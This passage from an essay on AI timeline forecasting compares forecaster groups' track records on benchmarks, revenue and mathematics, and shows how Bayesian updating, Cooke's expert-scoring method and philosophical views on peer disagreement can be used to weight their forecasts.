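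### A question that nearly closed the gap

In 2025 METR and the institute ran a pilot survey on the narrower question of whether automated AI research would speed up AI progress. Eight AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress in "effective compute", the extra computing power that older algorithms would need to match a newer system.

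The experts' median for this threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the experts gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimate.

A similar assumption about RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, had little effect on either group. Many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027, so the assumption gave them little reason to change their minds.

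The two groups agreed about acceleration but not about its consequences. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts mostly took rapid acceleration to imply AGI. Superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects.

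The pilot's crux looks far better than those from the adversarial collaboration, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The pilot's figure is how far the gap would shrink if AI succeeded at month-long projects, while the collaboration's 5% is an average over both possible answers, weighted by likelihood. The pilot was also tiny, and its participants sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so swapping a few of them could have changed the medians. The pilot still gives some reason to think that forecasters could agree on whether AI research is speeding itself up once they see AI do long research projects, even if they keep disagreeing about what happens next.

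### How forecasts have moved

News has changed forecasters' views more than debate has. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the LEAP panel forecast how important AI will be by 2040. It used the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 a technology of the century and 9 a technology of the millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Without any organised debate, the gap between the two groups fell by about half in nine months.

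About 74% of panellists stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. The average therefore rose even though some panellists became less impressed by AI.

Individual forecasters have moved their timelines in both directions. In 2025 several prominent forecasters shifted to later dates. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that progress that year would be very fast, perhaps fast enough for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by August. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical trend, but there were no very large jumps, despite several much bigger training runs.

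Early in 2026 the same kind of evidence pointed the other way. In January, Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Then METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. By March, Cotra expected the time horizon to exceed 100 hours by December.

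Kokotajlo and colleagues reacted to the same model. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for automated coding from three years to one. A single observation can therefore affect a forecast twice, as a new point on the trend and as a reason to lower the time horizon required.

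### Why the next update should be a surprise

If a forecaster expects to be more confident next month, they have a reason to be more confident now. For a rational forecaster, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might have tomorrow:

E[p tomorrow] = p today.

The forecaster at 50% from the earlier example sees a 40% chance that the report of a doubled pace will appear. The forecast will rise to 75% if it appears and fall to 33% if it doesn't. The weighted average, 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33%, is 50%.

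This rules out a predictable average change, though one direction can still be more likely than the other. A forecaster might expect a 90% chance of a small move to a later date and a 10% chance of a large move to an earlier one. Median dates have a built-in drift like this. If a year passes without AGI or other news, Group S's median moves about seven months later, and its members can predict this. The fair test therefore uses the probability of arrival by a fixed year, not the median date.

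The rule also applies only to a forecaster's own beliefs. The 50% forecaster thinks the report is fairly likely, so they expect the 15% forecaster to rise to about 19% on average. The 15% forecaster gives the report only a 26% chance, so they expect the other to fall to about 44% on average. Each can reasonably expect the other to move toward them. Short-timeline forecasters who say that everyone else will soon catch up with them are therefore restating their own forecast.

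Repeated moves in one direction are more worrying. If each update were equally likely to go either way, five in a row would go the same way only one time in sixteen. A run like that suggests the forecaster is reacting too weakly to each piece of news. But if five forecasters each move once after the same METR report, their moves count as only one.

In 2025, Matthew Barnett asked Erdil why not "update all the way" if all of Erdil's updates had been towards earlier dates. Erdil replied that there had been too few updates to show a bias. Erdil's median for AI that could do any remote job had moved from about 40 years away in 2023 to about 30, partly because AI companies' revenue had grown much faster than expected. Erdil's stated median for full automation has since come down to 2040, or 14 years away. The milestones are not identical, but the record now looks more like a series of updates in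 the same direction than it did when Barnett asked.

Helen Toner observed a similar shift across a whole community, in which timelines that used to count as short now count as long. If the same people had moved their dates earlier step by step, that would be fairly strong evidence that they had been underreacting, and a reason for them to move further than the latest news alone seems to justify. But the community's membership has also changed, and some of the shift may come from newcomers with earlier dates.

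Moving back and forth isn't automatically a sign of good judgement either. When a rational forecaster's probability for a yes-or-no event finally settles at 0 or 1, the squared changes along the way add up, on average, to

p₀(1 − p₀),

where p₀ is the starting probability. For a start of 30%, the total is 0.21. Someone who goes from 30% to 15%, then to 40%, 20% and 50%, has already used slightly more than that before learning the answer. One such path could be bad luck, but a habit of swinging this much would mean overreacting to news. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 to 2035 and back again within about a year and a half. That is poor evidence of a bias towards early dates, but it may mean that some of the moves were larger than the news deserved.

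## Which group has forecast AI better so far, and how much should that count?

Since 2022, forecasters who expected faster AI progress have mostly predicted what AI systems could do more accurately. But most predictions with the boldest early dates have failed, and the available records compare groups that only partly match forecasters with short and long timelines.

### Test scores, revenue and mathematics

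In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it. A forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

Todd made five formal forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel, starting in August 2025. He predicted faster progress than most panellists, but two of his forecasts were still far too slow. Those two covered FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems.

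| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
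| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The task-length forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, and METR published the 3.1-hour result before the survey closed. The superforecasters had previously expected slower progress than the experts, but in this survey their median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years before the experts' median.

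Todd blames two mistakes for the misses. Many of Todd's forecasts assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow halfway back to the older trend. Todd also treated each percentage point on a test as equal progress, but going from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Someone with any timeline could make the second mistake, because it is about how to read a test score.

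The largest error was in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2024, the median forecast was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

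Forecasters who answered later did only a little better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Assuming the same chance each year, that is about 6% a year, or roughly 7% by September 2026. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, was one of the few people who did expect it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". A single surprise of this size doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated, but it was one of several misses in the same direction.

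### The tournament's first results

The 2022 persuasion tournament gives a cleaner comparison, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions years in advance. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought four AI results that then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
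|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and superforecasters expected slower progress than experts on every AI question. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts were further off on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Experts forecast that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore partly reflect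 a general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. On these questions, combining everyone's forecasts was more useful than picking the right group. Taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations.

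Neither group had short timelines. When the tournament ended, the superforecasters' median forecast put its AGI-like milestone 38 years away, and the AI experts' put it 24 years away. The results therefore favour people with long timelines over people with even longer ones, and don't directly test the forecasts of anyone who in 2022 expected AGI within five years.

### Earlier and later timelines in the same survey

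The AI Digest survey allows a more direct comparison because its participants forecast what would happen in 2025 and also said when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared those who expected this by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five tests related to AI research, the early group averaged −0.014 and the later group averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A gap as large as the one between the groups' averages would appear by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally good.

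The early group tended to expect higher test scores, but this made no clear difference to its accuracy. Nine in ten participants expected such machines by 2040, though, so the "later" group contained few people with timelines as long as Group L's.

As a group, participants forecast test scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks where 1 is the level of human experts, their median was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems (88% against a result of 81%), and too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%). Some participants also gave 80% intervals, which contained the result about 81% of the time on average across the five tests, so their calibration was almost perfect.

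The forecasters were well calibrated about tests but not about AI's effects. They underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their 80% intervals contained it. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

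Forecasting well one year doesn't guarantee forecasting well the next. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey but then underestimated how fast time horizons would grow in early 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, discusses another of Cotra's predictions, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer this seemed to have failed too, though the result was more ambiguous on closer inspection.

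### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* was a story full of numbers that its authors could later check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the story. They found that, overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The results varied a lot by metric. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June, as predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the predicted pace if one uses the authors' model, or 66% if one uses the graph they originally published, which contained an error. The average also depends on how one groups the metrics. Averaging over individual predictions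 gives 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse measure.

Using later data, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90% by August 2026. Todd thinks this makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion by then, well above the $38 billion a year that the largest AI company in *AI 2027* earns in September 2026.

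In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the story. In the February grading, the speed-up had been among the quantities behind schedule. The reversal could reflect real acceleration or the difficulty of measuring the speed-up. The February figure was the group's own estimate, while the November one relied on METR's assessment, which gave a wide range.

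The scenario's pace is good evidence that its authors understood the near future better than most people did. It is weaker evidence about the explosive part set in 2027, which matters most for timelines, because the story up to late 2026 mainly continues existing trends. The authors also graded their own predictions, though they published the full list with the results.

### Dates that came too early

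Some short-timeline predictions have plainly failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 five had an outcome, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The site counts four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, which fell due in 2021
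- Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025

In March 2025, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* put the real share at about 40% of all code, and at 20–25% of the code that people put into use. A less famous forecaster expected AI to score 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

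Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on its wording. The Ledger marks Altman's claim about agents as a miss, but *AI 2027* made a similar prediction, that AI would work more like an employee in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it fairly accurate.

A list of failed forecasts is also bound to contain mostly early dates, because a prediction of AGI in 2025 can be proved wrong by 2026, while a prediction of 2060 can't be proved wrong for decades unless AGI arrives early. The survey date of 2054 for a famous mathematics problem also looked as if it couldn't be proved wrong for decades, until the mathematical results of 2026. A fair count would therefore include late dates for things that have already happened, as well as early dates for things that haven't.

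One important short-timeline forecast is now reaching its target date. Redwood Research's *What’s up with Anthropic predicting* notes that Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic defined "powerful AI" as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, engineering and mathematics.

Failed dates for human-level AI go back much further. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of it, made since the 1950s. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. A forecaster who always says "twenty years" gives no information about the date. Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and they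 agreed. People still repeat it. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres using 2012 research with that conclusion to play down a survey. The 15-to-25-year pattern still holds, and is a reason to distrust predictions of a round number of years. Many current forecasters no longer fit it, because the wait they predict has shrunk by much more than the time that has passed.

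### Little visible effect on the economy

So far AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of Danish workplaces that found minimal effects up to early 2024. They also cite a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Both studies cover much weaker systems than those of late 2026, but in October Todd still saw no large effects in the national figures.

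The lack of a visible economic boom so far doesn't favour long timelines, though people often think it does, because most short-timeline forecasters hadn't expected one by now. Todd thought AGI by 2030 was quite possible, but wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Sarma and colleagues note that electricity took decades to raise measured productivity. AI revenue of $100 billion a year, though far above forecasts, is only about 0.1% of the world economy.

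Suppose Group S had given an 85% chance of no visible effect by 2026, and Group L 97%. After seeing no effect, someone who had trusted them equally would now put 47% of the weight on Group S, down from 50%. If there were still no boom in 2035, the weight would shift much more.

### How a record changes the weights

Bayes' rule gives the exact change. If the weights on the two groups are w_S and w_L, and each group gave some probability to an event E, then after E happens the weight on Group S becomes

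w_S × P_S(E) / [w_S × P_S(E) + w_L × P_L(E)].

A group's forecasts gain weight if the group gave what happened a higher probability than the other group did, even if that probability was low.

Suppose the groups start with equal weight and three years pass without AGI. Group S had given this a 50% chance and Group L 97%, so the weight on Group S falls to

0.5 × 0.50 / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.97) = 34%.

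Group S's weight would be 46% after only one year and 13% after ten. After the three years, Group S puts the chance of AGI in the next five years at 67% and Group L puts it at 15%. With the new weights, the linear pool is 33%, a smaller drop from the initial 39% than one might expect.

Now add an invented test result. During those three years AI passes a test of long research projects. In the event that AGI had not arrived, Group S had given this a 60% chance and Group L 20%, so the result multiplies the odds on Group S by 3. Together with the three quiet years, the odds are

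(0.50/0.97) × 3 = 1.55,

which puts 61% of the weight on Group S and raises the pooled five-year chance to 47%. One favourable test has more than cancelled the missing AGI.

The condition "in the event that AGI had not arrived" matters because Group S's 60% might have combined a 90% chance of a pass if AGI arrived within three years with a 30% chance if it didn't. Since AGI did not arrive, only the 30% is relevant. The test then multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, and Group S ends with 44% of the weight. Forecasters with short timelines can therefore be right about a test and still gain little weight from it, if they expected a pass because they thought AGI would have arrived.

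The same arithmetic applies to two real forecasts. In 2023, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs was four years away, and Erdil's was 40. If the two forecasts start with equal weight and have lognormal curves like those of Groups S and L, three years without such AI lower the weight on Kokotajlo's from 50% to 38%. The drop is modest because Kokotajlo's curve already implied that such AI would probably take more than three years.

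### Scoring experts on test questions

Roger Cooke's studies of pooling also found that averaging dates gives ranges that are too narrow. He developed a method that weights experts without relying on prior trust in any of them. Analysts first ask each expert about ten or more quantities in the field whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value. These values divide the possibilities into four ranges, and the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

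The calibration score is the probability that an expert with perfect calibration would miss those shares by at least as much as this expert did. With n questions, and with sᵢ for the share of true values in range i and pᵢ for the share that should be there, analysts calculate

2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and look the result up in a standard table (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). They multiply the score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can win by giving enormous ranges. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. The rest go into a linear pool, weighted by their scores.

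Experts' calibration scores can differ widely. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For Expert A, one true value falls below the 5% mark, four fall between the 5% and 50% marks, four between the 50% and 95% marks, and one above the 95% mark. A's calibration score is 0.83. Expert B kept underestimating, so the counts for the same four ranges are zero, two, four and four, and B's score is 0.006. Even if B's ranges count as twice as informative as A's, A gets about 99% of the weight.

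The evidence for weighting experts by their scores on test questions is decent. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 professional studies and found that this method beat equal weights in 32 of them when they scored both on the questions used to set the weights. That is an easy test, because the weights were based on the answers to those same questions. When they set the weights on 80% of the questions and scored the results on the rest, the method still did better in 26 of the 33. Robert Clemen had earlier run a similar check on fewer studies and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Weights based on ten or so questions are noisy, and the method can give most of the influence to one or two people who were partly lucky.

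The main difficulty in applying Cooke's method to AI timelines would be the test questions. Analysts could ask about benchmark scores, revenue and the use of AI at work, since the answers arrive within a year or two. But the calibration score treats the questions as independent. If all four of B's surprises came from a single unexpected advance in language models, B would be penalized for four mistakes after making only one. Cooke's method also assumes that people who are well calibrated on the test questions will be well calibrated on the question of interest. In most of the studies, both involved the same kind of quantity, whereas a benchmark score next December and the arrival of AGI are much less alike.

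### From test scores to arrival dates

Treating correlated questions as independent can make a record look many times stronger than it is. In the persuasion tournament, the experts gave the four AI results probabilities between 2.2 and 3.7 times those the superforecasters gave. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That would be right only if the four results were independent, but they all depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models.

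An invented example shows how much this can matter. Both groups agree that AI progress over the next three years will be either fast or slow, and that AI has a 90% chance of passing any given test if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it's slow. Group S gives fast progress a 62.5% chance and Group L gives it 12.5%. For a single test, this gives the same 60% and 20% as before, a ratio of 3 to 1. If AI passes four such tests, multiplying the ratios gives 81 to 1. The correct ratio is about 5 to 1, and more tests would barely change it, because the tests are only evidence about whether progress was fast, and Group S thought that five times as likely as Group L did.

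Scores from different sets of questions can't be compared without more information. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that getting 85% of questions right means little until one knows how hard they were, so forecasters have to compete on the same ones. Todd's comparison of company leaders with superforecasters doesn't meet this standard, because the leaders made loose public statements about a few dramatic events, while the superforecasters gave numbers for questions that somebody else had written. In the tournament and the AI Digest survey, the groups answered the same questions, and the differences between them were smaller.

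Accurate forecasts of test results also don't guarantee accurate forecasts of what AI can do in the world. Sarma and colleagues warn that leading tests often become too easy within two years of release, and that the questions sometimes appear in AI systems' training data. Epoch AI says the tasks in RE-Bench are unusually tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code, so AI can do very well on such tasks without being able to run a research project.

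Some long-timeline forecasters, including Erdil, accept that AI is progressing fast on tests but doubt that this means much. Suppose half of Group L expected slow progress on tests and gave the observed results a 10% chance, while the other half expected fast progress and, like Group S, gave them 60%. Group L as a whole gave them 35%, so the results favour Group S by only 1.7 to 1. The effect within Group L is much larger, with the half that expected fast progress rising from 50% to 86% of the group's weight. This seems close to what has happened since 2022. The results are strong evidence against the view that AI's abilities would improve slowly, but weaker evidence against the view that jobs and factories will change slowly even if abilities improve fast.

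If 1.7 is roughly right, the tests almost exactly make up for what Kokotajlo's 2023 curve lost over the three years, and the pair are about even again. But the 1.7 is based on invented shares, and the ratio should be larger if few long-timeline forecasters expected such fast progress. Revenue also supports a somewhat higher ratio, because customers pay for useful work and nearly everyone underestimated how much they would pay. Even so, a ratio of 2 or 3 is far easier to defend than 65.

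There is little evidence on whether forecasters who are accurate over short periods are also accurate over long ones. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions such as who will win an election next year, and Astral Codex Ten notes that there is much less data on how they handle slow, society-wide or very strange events. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean noticeably towards either side, so neither side can cite them as support. These results are about catastrophes, and only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so they don't prove that accuracy is useless for judging timelines.

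The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the odds favoring the experts over the superforecasters should rise ninefold. If he doesn't, the odds favoring the superforecasters should rise by only about 9% (0.99/0.91), because both groups expected that outcome.

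## How should one person set the weights?

A person can use Bayes' rule to update the weights on Groups S and L after some of their forecasts resolve, but needs weights to start from. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which two equally capable people reach different conclusions from the same evidence. These philosophers disagree about how far each person should move towards the other's view.

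### Giving a peer equal weight

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Adam Elga imagines two friends who judge a horse race and consider each other equally good at it. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is equally confident that Horse B did. Elga argues that each should think they are equally likely to be right. If the first friend could reasonably stay 70% confident of being right in every such disagreement, then after many of them that friend would be almost certain of being the better judge, without ever learning who won a race. This is absurd, because comparing two sets of opinions can't show which is more accurate.

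Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion using a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should now find the two answers about equally likely. Neither can use their own answer as evidence that the other made the mistake, because a reason for blaming the other person has to be independent of the calculation in dispute.

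If the friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, you would have a reason to discount that answer, because a common-sense check like this is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. A forecaster who gives AGI a lower chance of arriving by 2040 than by 2030 has made a similar mistake, and anyone can discount that forecast without having a view about AI.

Members of Group S who regard Group L as their peers should therefore move from 70% to 39% for arrival within five years, and members of Group L should move up from 8% to 39%. An outsider who trusts both groups equally would also say 39%.

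Elga's rule also covers people who aren't peers. A reader should give someone the same chance of being right as the reader would have given before thinking the issue through, taking into account the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose a reader knew the groups' training, access to AI systems and past accuracy, but not their dates, and would have given Group S a 60% chance of being right if the groups disagreed. The reader should then give Group S a weight of 60%, which results in a 45% chance of arrival within five years.

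Forecasters who rely on recent trends and those who rely on the history of technology should either conclude that the other side is weighing the evidence badly or move towards its view. Some people would say instead that both sides are reasonable and just weigh the evidence differently. Christensen tests this idea with two doctors who must choose between a simpler theory of a patient's illness and one that fits the data slightly better. One doctor gives the simpler theory 65%, and the other gives it 35%. If the simpler theory calls for an excruciating treatment, it seems wrong for the first doctor to prescribe it while admitting that the second doctor's opinion has just as much support.

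### When expertise is part of the dispute

The equal weight view seems to require people to give up nearly every controversial opinion, since well-informed people disagree about almost everything interesting. Elga replies that people seldom regard their opponents as peers in such disputes. Ann and Beth, for example, disagree about abortion, whether humans have souls, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the questions related to abortion, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion itself. If Ann sets all the related questions aside, too little of her outlook remains to judge Beth's reliability.

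People who disagree about AI timelines also dispute a similar cluster of related questions. A member of Group S may think that Group L is also wrong about what test scores show, how much chips limit research and whether past technologies are a good guide. Group L can think the same of Group S, and each group can use these disagreements to dismiss the other.

Elga accepts this result for very deep disagreements but not for shallower ones, and disagreements about timelines are often shallower. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the concerned group gave almost the same probability that AI would beat people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. People who agree on that much can't reasonably treat each other's views on the remaining questions as worthless.

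Outsiders have to decide which kind of expertise matters. In its review of five groups of forecasters, 80,000 Hours notes that AI company leaders have inside knowledge but no expertise in forecasting. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had proven records on near-term events but knew less about AI, and some of their forecasts about computing power had already proved wrong. The review's author gives every group some weight but prefers to reason directly from the evidence.

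Elga's rule allows different weights for different subjects, so a reader doesn't need to rank these groups overall. They could give more weight to AI researchers on when AI will automate AI research, and more to economists on how quickly companies will use AI. They can then put these judgements into a logic tree, with separate weights at each fork.

### Whether good reasoning still counts

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once people know each other's opinions. Suppose the evidence supports giving a hypothesis 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while another misreads it and says 80%. Under equal weight, both should move to 50%, although only one of them made a mistake. Or suppose the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it and say 70% and 90%. They would settle on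 80%, and their agreement would make this badly mistaken opinion count as reasonable.

Under Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, a forecaster should weigh both the original evidence and what other people concluded from it. In the first case, the person at 20% should move up but stay below 50%. Other people's opinions matter because nobody can be certain they have reasoned well. Even a mathematician with a correct proof should become less confident if every colleague who independently checks it rejects it.

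Kelly's view is harder to follow than Elga's, because a person who misread the evidence may feel just as sure as one who didn't. But it sensibly lets the weights depend on how much of the evidence a reader has studied. For a reader who knows only that Group S says 70% and Group L says 8%, Kelly would weight equally reliable groups equally. A reader who has studied METR's report on Anthropic and the arguments about chips and data has some reason to favour the group whose reasoning held up better.

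Kelly also thinks that the opinions of enough independent peers will outweigh the original evidence. Shared errors weaken this effect, since a hundred forecasters who make the same mistakes may count for only about two independent ones. The reader's own study of the evidence can therefore matter more than the number of forecasters suggests.

Philosophers haven't settled the dispute. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that people who accept the equal weight view should become less confident in it when their peers reject it. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, the view that disagreement should make people much less confident has since received mostly negative attention. Someone setting weights can still use Elga's question to choose starting weights, then adjust them for the quality of the arguments, as Kelly recommends.

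### When two similar opinions add up

An average can never be higher than the highest opinion in it. Christensen noticed that this is sometimes wrong. If a doctor is 97% sure of a dose and a colleague who worked it out independently is 96% sure, the first doctor should become more confident, not less. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy. They propose a simple rule, Upco, for two people who give an event probabilities p and q:

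new probability = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

Upco multiplies the two people's odds. For the doctors it gives about 99.8%, and for two people who are each 60% sure of a fact it gives 69%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, using Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own, even if that person never describes it. It also shows that laypeople can sometimes use Upco to resolve disagreements between experts.

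The simple form of Upco assumes that the two people are equally reliable and have completely independent evidence. If two members of Group S met those conditions and each forecast 70%, they could combine their forecasts into 84%. If they had both reached 70% using the same data and the same model, they should stay at 70%.

The rule gives 17% when applied to one forecast from each group, well below the average of 39%, because it treats 50% as the opinion of someone with no evidence. Group L's 8% therefore counts as strong evidence against early arrival. But suppose that everyone would have started at 8%, based on the history of technology, and that Group L has found no reason to change that estimate. Its forecast then adds no evidence, and the combined answer is Group S's 70%. Easwaran and colleagues adapt their rule for this kind of shared background knowledge.

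It helps to ask people with long timelines whether they have evidence against early arrival or just haven't seen convincing evidence for it. Someone who has found a flaw in the case for self-reinforcing AI research is giving a reason to lower the probability of early arrival, while someone who hasn't examined that case is mostly reporting the assumption they started with.

### Epoch AI's weights in 2023

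In 2023 Epoch AI asked eight of its staff to weight ten published forecasts, five from models and five from people. They judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and how likely each person or group was to be well calibrated on this question. The results are now dated, but few organisations have published their weights in such detail.

The models were very different:

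- Cotra's biological anchors model estimated the computing power needed for transformative AI from human brains and evolution, then estimated when that much would be affordable.
- Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors treated past AI research as a series of failed attempts and calculated the chance that the next would succeed.
- The phase transitions model used the history of shifts to faster economic growth.
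- Another model forecast when scientists could simulate a whole human brain.
- The insights model extrapolated the rate of major discoveries in AI.

The human forecasts came from Samotsvety (a team with a strong record in forecasting contests), Metaculus, Cotra, Holden Karnofsky (a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy) and AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

| Forecast | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight | Median date |
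|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 14% to 83% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 28% | 8% to 50% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 16% | 4% to 29% | After 2100 |
| Brain simulation | 3% | 0% to 7% | 2064 |
| Insights | 3% | 0% to 15% | After 3000 |
| **All models, pooled** | | | **2089** |
| Samotsvety | 40% | 24% to 55% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 23% | 14% to 40% | 2039 |
| Cotra's own forecast | 17% | 5% to 47% | 2040 |
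| Karnofsky | 12% | 2% to 25% | 2060 |
| 2022 researcher survey | 8% | 1% to 18% | 2059 |
| **All people, pooled** | | | **2045** |

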